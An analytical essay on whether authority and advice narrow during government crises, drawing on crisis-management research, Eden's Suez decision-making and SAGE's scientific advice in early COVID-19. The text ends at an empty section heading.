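One of the oldest claims from political scientists who study governments directly is that authority contracts in a crisis, so that fewer and more senior people make the decisions. Charles Hermann made this claim in a 1963 article, which Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management* alongside a 1993 article that challenges it.

In Hermann's account, authority contracts when decisions move up the hierarchy, when fewer people or offices take part in them, or when the same people have to decide more often. He saw the last two at the United States Patent Office, where officials who could rule on applications were leaving while the backlog grew, so fewer people had more rulings to make. Contraction need not reduce the advice a leader hears, because a president can take a decision away from the departments and still ask all of them what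 to do.

Hermann cites research by the psychologist Dean Pruitt that distinguishes the effects of danger and time pressure in a government department. The more a problem endangered American objectives, the more senior the official who had to approve the response, and the more coordination the response required. When time pressure rose, by contrast, officials consulted fewer people. This is unusually direct evidence that lack of time narrows counsel. But Hermann reports only that the results were statistically significant, not how large they were, and they describe department officials rather than heads of government.

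### Why decisions move upwards

Governments concentrate decisions at the top in a crisis partly for speed. An ordinary proposal passes through several layers of officials, and leaders who believe they have only hours cannot wait for that. Hannes Adomeit, writing on Soviet behaviour in crises, observed that under time pressure the leading figures confer only with the colleagues they consider most skilful, trusted and powerful, and that dissent has to wait until the crisis is over.

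Decisions also move upwards because those who will answer for the outcome want to control it. Subordinates may pass decisions up too. The sociologist Morris Janowitz found that as a military situation becomes more like a crisis, officers can more easily claim that a new problem is outside their jurisdiction and needs orders from above.

Secrecy may lead leaders to consult fewer people even when they have plenty of time. Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Making and Coordinating*, describe how President Obama held five meetings in March 2011 on the plan to attack Osama bin Laden's compound and gave the order some weeks later. If he kept the circle small, the risk that a leak would warn bin Laden is a more likely reason than lack of time.

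The public also expects leaders to take charge. At the Heizel stadium in Brussels in 1985, Liverpool supporters attacked Italian spectators before the European Cup final, and 39 people died in the panic. Belgium's interior minister stayed at his apartment and let officials at the stadium decide whether to play the match because he thought they were better placed to judge. He promised to take responsibility for their decision. The press and parliament accused him of indifference and showed little interest in whether his restraint had helped. A minister who remembers that reaction will probably go to the scene and take charge in the next crisis.

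More time would remove only the first of these reasons.

### Other patterns

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) accept that small groups at the top make the critical decisions in many international crises, but they object that researchers had concentrated on American presidents and the European monarchs of 1914. They looked instead at disasters, riots and hostage-takings, and at the people on the scene as well as those in the capital. They describe seven patterns that differ from centralisation.

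Sometimes authority moves down without anyone planning it. After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, managers on the ground still wanted to attempt the Moon landing. The astronauts, who had felt the jolt, had a better sense of the damage, and ground control gradually gave them a larger part in bringing the craft home. Time pressure had a similar effect on the Dutch police in the early 1980s. A local commander who needed reinforcements during a riot was supposed to apply through the mayor and the provincial governor, with the Home Office consulted before a decision. Instead, commanders called their colleagues directly and got permission afterwards.

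Leaders may also have too much to handle. In December 1975, South Moluccan gunmen seized a Dutch train and killed two hostages, and they were still holding the train when sympathisers took over the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans gave national authorities control of the response to terrorism, but with the ministers' crisis centre under heavy pressure, Amsterdam's mayor took a prominent role in the second siege.

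The article also counts Richard Nixon's conduct during the 1973 Middle East war as informal decentralisation. Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. He quickly accepted Kissinger's hint that the United States should raise its nuclear alert. Authority moved down a level, but largely to one person, so the circle of counsel can be as small under a distracted president as under a domineering one.

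Governments sometimes delegate decisions before a crisis. American strategists feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the command system in Washington before anyone there could respond. Presidents since Eisenhower have therefore authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if that happened, because there might be no time to consult the president.

In other cases, leaders make no decision. The officials who gathered in the Heizel stadium's VIP lounge never considered stopping the television broadcast, and many viewers took its continuation as a sign of indifference. Inaction can also be deliberate. The public prosecutor and the justice minister chose not to attempt arrests that night because there were too few police and the crowd was aggressive.

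In paralysis, by contrast, events overwhelm the person who should act. In June 1966, a crowd of angry construction workers in Amsterdam turned on a newspaper, and its editor sent the mayor, Gijs van Hall, increasingly urgent calls for help. Van Hall ignored the notes and did not tell his advisers what they said. The worst danger passed when the crowd went for lunch. His advisers were in the room throughout, so anyone judging by attendance would think he had plenty of counsel. Hermann cites a related conclusion from E. P. Torrance's review of small-group research, which found that an extremely threatened leader either takes all power from others or gives up the leader's own.

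A strict hierarchy can paralyze people lower down. Several Belgian gendarmes saw how serious the fighting at Heizel was becoming during the 25 minutes in which it escalated. Their instructions were vague, they could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to go over his head.

The remaining patterns are rivalry between agencies, improvisation by people at the scene, and leaders' attempts to pass responsibility to others. Of these, rivalry affects dissent most. Agencies whose budgets depend on how well they perform in a crisis have reason to argue, and a crisis centre may be little more than a place where they bargain. The article predicts that agencies will suspend these quarrels when leaders think they have only minutes or hours to act, and resume them when the urgency fades. If so, a leader with more time will hear more disagreement, though some of it will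 come from agencies defending their own interests.

It also predicts that, under time pressure, leaders of rigid hierarchies will centralise further, while leaders of more flexible organisations will either let decisions move down or avoid responsibility. These predictions are for later researchers to test. The article's cases were chosen to illustrate the patterns, so they show that alternatives to centralisation exist but not how common they are.

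### Who took charge in 77 crises

In 77 of Hermann and Dayton's 81 cases, policymakers saw a serious threat. The researchers divided these cases by whether the policymakers felt hurried and whether they had anticipated the event. The table shows how often authority contracted to the top leadership, how often policymakers developed options, and how often the researchers found groupthink.

| How policymakers saw the event | Cases | Authority contracted | Developed options | Groupthink |
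|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated, with time to act | 39 | 46% | 65% | 53% |
| Anticipated, with little time | 7 | 67% | 45% | 17% |
| Surprise, with time to act | 16 | 67% | 83% | 33% |
| Surprise, with little time | 15 | 61% | 71% | 50% |

When policymakers had anticipated the event, authority contracted more often if they also felt hurried. When the event surprised them, authority contracted in about two-thirds of cases whether or not they felt hurried, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Hermann and Dayton suggest that a surprise brings in the top leaders almost at once, who can then choose whom else to include. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, the first President Bush and his advisers were surprised but believed they could gain time, which they used to build a coalition and move troops.

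NATO's campaign over Kosovo was different because the allies had anticipated the crisis and thought they had time to plan. Its commander, General Wesley Clark, described policymaking by committee, often with more deliberation than action.

The other columns show why counting decision-makers can be misleading. Policymakers who were surprised but had time were the most likely to develop options, even though authority had usually contracted. Groupthink was most common when policymakers had anticipated the crisis and had time to respond, the cases in which authority contracted least. Hermann and Dayton attribute the groupthink to groups of near-equals who all want to remain part of the process.

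The evidence is fairly weak. In the smallest group, a single case changes the result by about 14 percentage points, and the researchers accepted differences that would arise by chance up to one time in ten, a looser standard than usual. Graduate students wrote the case studies, and the researchers discarded about 30% of them for poor quality or missing information. The data on policymakers' perceptions and on their behaviour come from the same case study, so a student who described a shocking event may have been more inclined to describe a leader taking charge. Authority contracted in 46% of the anticipated, unhurried cases, but it is unclear whether that is high because the study has no comparison with ordinary decisions.

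Following the same governments over time would help with the last problem. Drake's *Who Decides?* compares American and Israeli decision-making during a crisis and the transition out of it, and finds that decisions by a single group became more common as the crisis subsided. If a crisis simply shrank decision-making to one small group and calm opened it up again, such decisions should have become less common. But the finding does not by itself show that the circle widened, because a single group can replace either a leader who decided alone or several bodies that had to bargain. Signs that earlier decisions had gone badly changed who decided while the crisis was still under way in the United States, but only after the fighting ended in Israel.

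On the morning of 6 October 1973, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's deciding group had seven members. *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973* lists the prime minister, Golda Meir, the defence minister and his assistant, the chief of staff, two other cabinet ministers, and Eli Zeira, the intelligence chief, but none of Zeira's analysts, who were divided. The list shows that a small group can depend on one person's account of what the experts think, but not that Meir's circle had narrowed, since seven may have been a normal number for her. *The Two Group Decision Model* argues that a leader and a few advisers typically form the critical group in a crisis, but that a second group also takes part.

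### The centralisation reflex

Governments may also concentrate power because they believe it works. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024), in *The Politics of Crisis Management in the Netherlands*, call this belief the centralisation reflex. In 2000, a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede, killing 23 people and overwhelming the local emergency services. Months later, a bar fire in Volendam killed 14. The Dutch government then created 25 safety regions to pool municipal resources. Under a law that took effect in 2010, the mayor of the largest city in a region directs the response to a crisis there.

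Terrorism led to centralisation at the national level in the Netherlands. After the attacks of September 2001 and the murders of the politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002 and the film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004, the government appointed a national counterterrorism coordinator. The coordinator's mandate soon grew to include public order and safety more broadly. The coordinator's organisation now houses the national crisis centre, where ministers meet. The centre has considerable power in an emergency.

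Meanwhile, Dutch newspapers increasingly used the word "crisis" in connection with policy, although the number of major accidents and attacks did not rise notably. Boin and colleagues suggest that the growing sense of crisis encouraged centralisation, but they call this an interpretation and say they can't establish a causal link. They also warn that leaders who want more power may be readier to call a problem a crisis. In that case, the crisis would not have caused the concentration of power, even though the two occurred together.

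Moving decisions upwards does not always shrink the circle of advisers. As Boin, 't Hart and colleagues explain, responsibility for coordination typically shifts to a regional, national or international body when a crisis crosses boundaries or exceeds what local authorities can manage. A flood that covers four towns needs somebody to coordinate the four mayors, and that person may have more specialists to consult than any of the mayors had. However, the mayors may lose influence, or think they have. 't Hart and Sundelius (2013), in *Crisis management revisited*, observe that local authorities easily interpret central initiatives as attempts to take over. They recommend building the response from local and specialist units, which governments can combine like Lego bricks, and consulting several experts, because experts often disagree in crises.

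### Decisions below the top

People at the scene make many of the decisions in a crisis, whatever the formal arrangements. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, the captains of nearby ships began the rescue themselves. The captain of the largest vessel coordinated it at sea and resisted the government's attempts to do so. Senior politicians and officials hurriedly set up a policy centre, but it could only monitor reports, handle the press and control the crowds of volunteers.

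't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin say that people below the top leaders improvise in almost every crisis, and that researchers who watch only the leaders miss it. This improvisation can also affect the leaders' own choices. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, apparently because local commanders improvised under time pressure. The decision, which leaders in Moscow had not made, increased the danger of war.

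Some choices do belong at the top. After the London bombings of July 2005, hundreds of rescue workers could treat the injured without a minister's guidance. But rescue workers at one station could not decide whether to shut down public transport across the city. Somebody with a view of the whole network had to weigh the chaos a shutdown would cause against the risk of more bombs on the trains.

Whether governments concentrate decisions at the top in a crisis usually depends on the decision and on who can carry it out. A small group at the top is most likely to decide when an international threat takes a government by surprise, the response requires secrecy, and the head of government can order it directly. Leaders are less likely to narrow their circle when they have anticipated the problem and have time, or when the response depends on agencies and local authorities with powers of their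 own.

Time pressure encourages leaders to consult fewer people, but it often encourages people at the scene to act without asking their leaders. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, reviewed more than 100 studies for the American military and concluded that people consider fewer alternatives when they feel more time pressure. They found that the evidence on how well different organisational structures work in a crisis was inconclusive.

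## Why did Anthony Eden keep officials and lawyers out of the Suez decision?

Hennessy (1996) writes in *The Colonel and the Drawing Room* that Anthony Eden's premiership is remembered in British government as a lesson in how not to do the job, largely because of the Suez crisis of 1956. Eden excluded many of his advisers although he was not short of time. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July, and Israel attacked Egypt 95 days later, on 29 October. British and French forces then intervened, supposedly to separate the two armies. In fact, the three governments had planned the attack together, and most of the British officials who would normally have advised on such a plan did not know it existed.

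### A policy in one day

Eden was hosting a state function in Downing Street when the news reached London. According to King's *British Prime Ministers Since 1945* (2016), Eden called a meeting as soon as the function ended, with the chiefs of staff, four ministers, the French ambassador and an American diplomat. In an account published by CVCE (2001), a European history archive, a French participant recalls telling Eden that night that the issue was a legal one for the company but essentially political for the British and French governments. He says Eden agreed and called it a test of strength that Nasser must not win.

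The Cabinet met the next morning and agreed without dissent to reverse the nationalisation, by force if necessary and even if Britain had to act alone. King points out that ministers took less than 24 hours to settle on a policy they never modified. There was no obvious need for such speed, since ships kept passing through the canal normally until the invasion.

Eden set up the Egypt Committee to run the military preparations and the diplomacy, and it first met that evening. Its members were Eden, the foreign secretary Selwyn Lloyd, the chancellor Harold Macmillan, the defence minister Walter Monckton, Lord Salisbury and Lord Home. King regards all of them except Monckton as eager supporters of Eden's policy, and Monckton did not voice his doubts until September. R. A. Butler, who acted as Eden's deputy without the title, was only marginally involved.

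Eden wrote in August that he wanted "the narrowest possible circle", but the committee did not stay small. Hennessy reports that 22 ministers, eight military figures, ten civil servants and eight secretaries attended at one time or another, 48 people in all. Ten other Cabinet committees also dealt with parts of the crisis. Even so, according to Open Book Publishers' *Suez*, the committee excluded many senior policymakers, and most Foreign Office officials knew nothing of the invasion plans.

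Britain's allies knew little more than the officials and lawyers Eden had excluded. In August, a conference in London drew up proposals for international control of the canal. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, took them to Cairo in September, where Nasser rejected them. Yet Australia's external affairs minister, Richard Casey, wrote in his diary that his government knew nothing about the military side.

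### Fifteen days in October

By early October, Britain and France had military plans but no excuse for using them. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) uses the participants' diaries, memoirs and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. On 14 October, a French general, Maurice Challe, visited Eden at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. He proposed that Israel attack Egypt near the canal so that Britain and France could occupy the area as peacemakers. Eden was delighted, but Anthony Nutting, a junior Foreign Office minister who was also there, was strongly opposed.

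Lloyd was in New York, negotiating a settlement with the Egyptian foreign minister. Eden called him home, and he arrived on 16 October while several ministers were discussing the French plan. Nutting took him aside and explained the plan, and Lloyd said Britain must have nothing to do with it. Eden then took Lloyd to lunch, persuaded him, and flew with him to Paris the same day to meet the French prime minister.

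No officials attended the Paris meeting. Lord Gladwyn, the British ambassador there, met Eden and Lloyd at the airport, and Eden told him in the car that he could not attend. Gladwyn recounted this to Hennessy (1987) in *An oral history of Suez* and said he had been furious. He protested to Lloyd in writing and considered resigning, but stayed because he thought it would do nobody any good.

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, wanted firm British promises. On 22 October, Lloyd and his private secretary, Donald Logan, travelled secretly to a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, to meet him and the French. The next evening, the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, came to London and talked to Eden and Lloyd for a couple of hours. Again no officials were present, and there is no official record of what they said about the plan.

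Early on 24 October, Eden gave a Foreign Office official, Patrick Dean, a 15-minute briefing before breakfast and sent him to Sèvres with Logan. Eden told him the French and Israelis shared his views on Nasser but left out the details. By the time Dean arrived, the others were working from a six-point plan that he and Logan had never heard of, though Pineau said Eden had accepted it.

The result was the seven-article Protocol of Sèvres. Israel would launch a large attack on the evening of 29 October. The next day, Britain and France would appeal to both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and would ask Egypt alone to accept occupation of key positions. If Egypt refused, they would attack it early on 31 October. The sixth article bound all three governments to strict secrecy. Dean, who had not expected anyone to write the plan down, signed subject to his government's approval.

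Eden had not expected a written agreement either. The following day he sent Dean and Logan back to Paris to persuade the French and Israelis to destroy it. They waited for hours in a locked reception room at the French foreign ministry before Pineau returned to tell them that neither government would agree. Eden then had the British copies and the English translation collected and destroyed. The French copy disappeared, but Ben-Gurion kept his, and Israel allowed the BBC to photocopy it in 1996.

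The Cabinet heard parts of this story. On 23 October, ministers learned that secret talks had taken place in Paris with Israeli representatives, and that Israel seemed unlikely to launch a full-scale attack alone. Two days later, Eden told them that Israel was preparing to attack after all, and that if British forces went in, the government would have to risk being accused of colluding with Israel. He didn't mention the protocol, which Dean had signed the day before. Hennessy cites the biographer Robert Shepherd, who thinks Eden misled his colleagues by presenting an agreed plan as a contingency.

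Israel attacked on schedule. British and French aircraft began bombing on 31 October, paratroops dropped on 5 November and the main force landed a day later. The United States blocked British access to emergency funds, and Macmillan warned of economic collapse. Eden ordered a ceasefire from midnight on 6 November. Logan was listening from the officials' seats on 20 December when Eden told the House of Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack.

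### The lawyers Eden didn't ask

The Law Officers (the Attorney General and the Solicitor General) are the government's most senior legal advisers. Head of Legal (2016), a law blog, has reproduced the Suez file of Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller, then Attorney General. It shows that on 12 October, well before the attack and two days before Challe's visit to Chequers, he wrote to the Lord Chancellor, Lord Kilmuir, that Egypt's seizure of the company's property would not justify force. In a handwritten draft of his memorandum, he based this view on two treaties. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had outlawed war as an instrument of national policy, and the United Nations Charter ruled out force because Egypt had made no armed attack.

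Kilmuir was one of the four ministers at Eden's first meeting on 26 July. He replied on 15 October that he could not agree, and rewrote the memorandum to reach the opposite conclusion, as Head of Legal recounts. He argued that Egypt had committed a crime of aggression by ending the canal's international character, much as Hitler had by sending troops into the Rhineland, and that the countries affected could use force in self-defence. He also argued that Egypt had acknowledged this international character in a convention of 1888, but somebody in the Attorney General's office wrote in the margin that Egypt had not signed it.

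Manningham-Buller, the Attorney General, wrote again on 1 November, this time to Lloyd, with a copy to Eden. Lloyd had told the Commons the previous day that the intervention was lawful because British citizens were in danger. Manningham-Buller said he could not devise any argument to justify either the ultimatum or the threat to occupy Egyptian territory. He complained that people would assume the Law Officers had approved the intervention, when "in fact we were not consulted".

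Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, wrote to the Attorney General, Manningham-Buller, on 6 November that the Foreign Office lawyers entirely agreed with him. Head of Legal (2017) reproduces the letter. Fitzmaurice had also reminded Lloyd that a Lord Chancellor has no role as the government's legal adviser, so the Law Officers had an "absolutely unanswerable case" for complaint. Manningham-Buller sent a short, approving reply on 7 November, after the ceasefire had begun.

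Eden kept out the lawyers whose job was to advise him, but Kilmuir, whose opinion suited him, was close at hand from the first night. His circle therefore still included a lawyer, but no longer one who disagreed with him about the law. The Spectator (2003) reports that Eden received a summary of the Law Officers' opinion, and he certainly had the Attorney General's letter by 1 November.

### Time, secrecy and conviction

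Lack of time is the easiest of the five possible causes of narrowing to dismiss. Eden had 15 days even counting only from Challe's visit, and the conspirators had chosen the date of the attack themselves. French leaders did press for haste at Sèvres, partly because winter was coming. But the Cabinet met on 23, 24 and 25 October, so Eden had three chances to tell ministers about the plan. Dean's briefing lasted 15 minutes because Eden told him so little.

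Secrecy also explains a good deal of the exclusion. The plan depended on a pretence, and one talkative official could have ruined it. Eden kept out the British ambassadors in Paris and Washington, the Commonwealth governments and most of the Foreign Office. People who are left out can also deny things honestly. Frontline's *The truth and the diplomat* claims that President Kennedy excluded Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, from discussions of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba so that Stevenson could deny American involvement. Lord Sherfield, the ambassador in Washington until October 1956, told Hennessy that he probably could not have taken part in deceiving the Americans. If Eden suspected this, he had a practical reason not to tell Sherfield about the plan.

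But secrecy cannot explain why Eden shut out Nutting, who had known of the plan since 14 October. Eden had promised to send him to Paris with Britain's answer, but changed his mind when Nutting opposed the plan. Secrecy explains even less well why he excluded the Law Officers. Whether the nationalisation justified force was already a public question, and Lord McNair, a former president of the International Court of Justice, had argued in the House of Lords in September that it did not. Eden could have asked his Attorney General the same question without mentioning Israel. He also did more than keep a military plan from the enemy. He ordered the British copies of the protocol destroyed four days before the attack, and went on denying the agreement long after the fighting had ended.

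The remaining explanation is Eden's conviction. In March 1956, after Jordan dismissed the British general who commanded its army, Eden telephoned Nutting and screamed that he wanted Nasser destroyed. When Nutting asked who would replace Nasser, Eden said he did not care if there was anarchy in Egypt. So four months before the crisis began, Eden already had what Kruglanski calls a need for specific closure, a desire for a particular outcome.

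Eden's habits also made this worse. King describes him as taking even mild disagreement badly, and as having replaced the forceful Macmillan with the deferential Lloyd at the Foreign Office in December 1955. Eden's command of foreign affairs probably discouraged his colleagues from questioning him. But these habits are only part of the explanation, because in his first year the Cabinet met often, talked freely and sometimes reached conclusions he would not have chosen. By comparison, his circle did narrow over Suez, at least in October.

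### Was it the drugs?

Many people have blamed Eden's health. Operations on his bile duct in 1953 had gone wrong and left him with recurring fevers. On 9 January 1957, hours before he resigned, he told the Cabinet that he had relied on drugs and stimulants since the operations. He had increased the drugs considerably after Nasser seized the canal, and then increased the stimulants to counteract them. Hennessy cites Hugh L'Etang, a doctor who studied illness in political leaders and attributed Eden's condition to infection and stimulant medication. The stimulants almost certainly included Benzedrine, an amphetamine.

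Eden's illness and the amphetamines probably impaired his judgment, and the drugs may have made him more excitable and less patient with opposition. But they do not explain the policy. His outburst to Nutting came months before he increased the doses, and colleagues who were not taking the drugs agreed with him. Macmillan called Suez a question of survival, and Home told Eden that Britain was finished if it lost the Middle East. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, compared Nasser's conduct to that of Hitler and Mussolini, though he warned early on that Labour could not support unilateral action against international opinion.

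King thinks that Eden would probably have made the same mistakes in perfect health. Lucas, in *Divided We Stand*, also objects to accounts that rest on Eden's "irrational" behaviour. He points to pressure from Macmillan, newspapers that called the prime minister weak, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, which insisted that Nasser was a Soviet puppet. Because the people around Eden shared his fears, it is hard to tell whether illness changed his decisions. It might still have affected how he treated the few who disagreed, but he was known for his temper before the crisis.

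### Would more advice have stopped the invasion?

The Attorney General's conduct suggests that consulting more people might have changed little. Manningham-Buller believed that the invasion was unlawful but supported it anyway. On 1 November, the day he complained to Lloyd, he wrote to Butler, who was about to defend the government in the Commons. Head of Legal shows that he had no legal argument to offer, so he suggested justifying the action by expediency and the intentions behind the UN Charter. On 13 November, he told Eden that he supported the government's actions, but that the Law Officers' position would become impossible if ministers again made legal claims that the Law Officers could not accept. He stayed in office until 1962, when he replaced Kilmuir as Lord Chancellor.

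Had Eden consulted the Attorney General in October, he would most likely have received a clear opinion that force was illegal, then invaded anyway and defended the invasion on other grounds. But a formal opinion would have put the issue before the Cabinet, and ministers would have had to overrule the government's highest legal authority. How many wavering ministers it would have swayed cannot be known. On 1 November, the Attorney General worried about the consequences if his view became known.

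It is harder to judge whether Eden also shut out the Cabinet. Hennessy argues that ministers heard enough on 23 and 25 October to work out what they had not been told, and that if they were deceived, they had largely deceived themselves. He thinks the Cabinet should have reasserted its authority then, instead of on 6 November, after a week of war. At least four senior or middle-ranking ministers had doubts, including Monckton and Butler, but most of the Cabinet stayed silent. King doubts that including Butler in the inner group would have made any material difference, and says most historians agree.

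People who were only partly informed found it easier to stay silent. Nutting and Edward Boyle, a junior Treasury minister, resigned, but another junior minister of the time, writing in The Spectator (1986), observed that it is harder to find grounds for resigning if you don't know what is going on. Civil servants faced a similar difficulty and were also used to obeying. Sir Richard Powell, then the most senior official at the Ministry of Defence, told Hennessy that all officials had doubts about Suez but would typically carry out their instructions. After the attack, some Foreign Office under-secretaries circulated a protest, though a writer in The Spectator (1967) suspected that they mostly resented being left out.

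The operation ended because Eden misjudged the United States, despite having received plenty of good advice. Eisenhower wrote to him on 31 July that he should exhaust every diplomatic route first, and repeated the warning in September. Sherfield had warned unequivocally from Washington that the president would not condone force. The Joint Intelligence Committee had told ministers that threatening Egypt would neither bring Nasser down nor reverse the nationalisation. In *Lessons from Suez*, a report on the operation, the British general Keightley (1957) noted that planners had repeatedly told the government it would fail without enough support from Western opinion. Eden ignored all these warnings. He believed until the end that the Americans would not desert Britain, and Macmillan made the same mistake.

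Another adviser repeating these warnings would probably not have changed the outcome. Only telling the whole Cabinet about Sèvres might have made a difference, because ministers could have refused to go along, whereas Sherfield and the intelligence committee could only advise. Eden evidently feared the plan's exposure enough to have the papers destroyed, but it is not clear whether he feared his colleagues, the Americans or how history would judge him.

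### What Thatcher heard in 1982

Hennessy records how the Suez crisis influenced a later prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. On the Sunday after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, she asked a senior civil servant over lunch how to run a war. The civil servant, whom Hennessy does not name, told her that she needed a small war cabinet that met regularly "come hell or high water", without a lot of bureaucrats hanging around.

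He hadn't written this down beforehand, and he described the conversation to Hennessy many years later, so he may have polished the wording. He said he was drawing on Berlin, Korea, Malaya and Cuba as well as Suez. But he called Suez a monumental cock-up, and said the biggest shambles of all was a committee on preparing for war that met at the time. He objected to bodies whose members would not take decisions. He thought too many people had been involved in Suez and that the remedy was a smaller circle.

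Someone who had watched the events at Sèvres could have drawn the opposite conclusion. The official was remembering the crowded committees, while Gladwyn was remembering being shut out of a meeting between two prime ministers and their foreign ministers. Both memories are accurate. The Egypt Committee did grow unwieldy, and it stopped meeting in mid-October, just when Eden and Lloyd were committing Britain to the plan without it.

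In 1996 Hennessy drew up rules for a war cabinet, which he limited to six regular ministers. He also wanted it to stay as close as possible to the full Cabinet, guard against tunnel vision, and have enough support from the military, the civil service and the diplomats. Hennessy thinks Eden broke every rule, though he is somewhat uncertain about the intelligence. But the Egypt Committee that Eden appointed in July had six members, which was within the limit.

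## Was scientific advice too narrow in the first months of COVID-19?

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, two senior officials invited scientists to the government's main scientific advisory group, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and told ministers what the group had concluded. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not choose its members, whereas Eden had decided for himself which advisers to leave out of the Suez plan. If the advice was too narrow, these arrangements may explain it more than Johnson's preferences do.

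### How SAGE's advice reaches ministers

In an emergency, the Cabinet Office can convene COBR, the government's crisis committee, in as little as 30 minutes. COBR then asks for SAGE and sends it questions. According to the UK Government's explainer *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), SAGE typically meets before COBR, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser then represents SAGE at COBR.

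A former chief scientific adviser who attended many of these groups and chaired a few writes in The Conversation that the experts normally come from government departments when time is short, and that organisers bring in specialists from around the country when there is more time. The adviser adds that people should listen to dissenters, who help to challenge groupthink, but that dissenters are not part of the consensus and people need not follow them.

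The organisers had some time, as SAGE first met on 22 January 2020, 61 days before the lockdown of 23 March. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired SAGE, and Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, was co-chair. Hallett (2025) describes how they ran the group in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the public inquiry she chairs.

SAGE has no standing members. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants with SAGE's secretariat, choosing specialists in the fields that seemed most relevant, including people who had modelled epidemics such as Ebola. Departments could send observers, who could ask questions or clarify points but not join the debate. After each meeting, the secretariat wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, which the co-chairs approved. Vallance and Whitty also briefed Johnson in person.

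Very little information came back to SAGE from ministers. Vallance and Whitty did not tell the group what ministers had discussed, which helped protect the scientists from political influence but also made it hard for them to know whether ministers had understood their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science sub-group, said that advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole".

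### Experts the government already knew

The early group included doctors, epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists. It did not cover economics, because SAGE's role did not include the economic effects of infections or restrictions. The government relied mainly on the Treasury for that, and the Treasury had no ready model of a pandemic's effect on the economy. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that human behaviour was a huge challenge for the analysis. Yet Hallett points out that the Treasury did not use SAGE's behavioural scientists.

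Even within the sciences that SAGE covered, the organisers tended to invite people they knew. Vallance acknowledged this and called it a risk to diversity. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling sub-group, which made its advice less robust. His complaint does not quite fit the former adviser's account that short notice favours government scientists, because these researchers worked at universities, though the government already knew them.

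Some of these connections were more than ten years old. In testimony to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*18 October 2023*), Rubin said he had been an ex officio member of the behavioural committee that advised the government during the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic. The committee for new respiratory viruses and the modelling group also existed before COVID-19.

Whitty replied that a group with every possible representative would have been impossibly large, leaving members less opportunity to challenge one another. Hallett accepts this danger but thinks a better balance was possible without a much bigger group. The modelling group had some protection against relying on one model, because its members compared work from several universities, including Warwick and Exeter, before sending it to SAGE. That comparison should have exposed errors specific to one team, but probably not assumptions that all the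 teams shared. For example, models typically assumed that only official restrictions would change people's behaviour, whereas behaviour changed a great deal and often unpredictably.

Scientists outside SAGE could not check its work at first, because the government did not publish its minutes or the names of its members. Vallance said the established practice was to wait until an emergency was over, and also cited security and the need for confidentiality while ministers considered their options. In the spring, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist, said the secrecy was the main reason for creating it.

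The government published a first batch of SAGE papers on 20 March, the names of consenting members on 4 May and all the minutes on 29 May. Vallance, who had started the process that led to publication, told the Inquiry that the papers and minutes should have been public from the beginning. The government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes by 30 April 2021, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. But scientists outside SAGE had almost nothing to examine in the weeks before the first lockdown, when their criticism might have changed the decision.

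### Disagreement that never reached the minutes

Even a varied group gives narrow advice if its disagreements don't reach the people who decide. Hallett found that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling sub-group, said SAGE emphasised consensus too much, which gave policymakers too few options and steered them towards a particular decision. He also said officials and ministers did not always hear the minority view.

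SAGE adopted this approach because of earlier criticism. Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response recommended giving ministers a single, unified statement of scientific advice. Whitty and others said such a statement should give the central view and the range of opinion around it, not force a compromise. But the minutes only occasionally gave a level of confidence, and Whitty later thought they should have done so from the start.

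Whitty also pointed out that ministers had other ways of learning about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of views in their spoken briefings, and the departments' observers heard the whole debate. Hallett replies that the briefings helped only the people who were present or had access to a record. She is also unsure whether observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus on different grounds. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on a single person's view. Vallance's notes from 2020 give this some support, describing Johnson as "bamboozled" after a meeting on schools and unable to grasp doubling times. A leader who cannot follow the central view is unlikely to judge well between several competing ones. However, Van-Tam's argument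 doesn't justify leaving out the reasons for a disagreement, which the co-chairs could have explained along with the conclusion.

Hallett concludes that the consensus approach worked on balance. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said that reaching consensus took two days at most. Hallett thinks that recording every variation of opinion would have taken too long, but she recommends that future minutes state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options.

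### Did ministers or scientists narrow the options?

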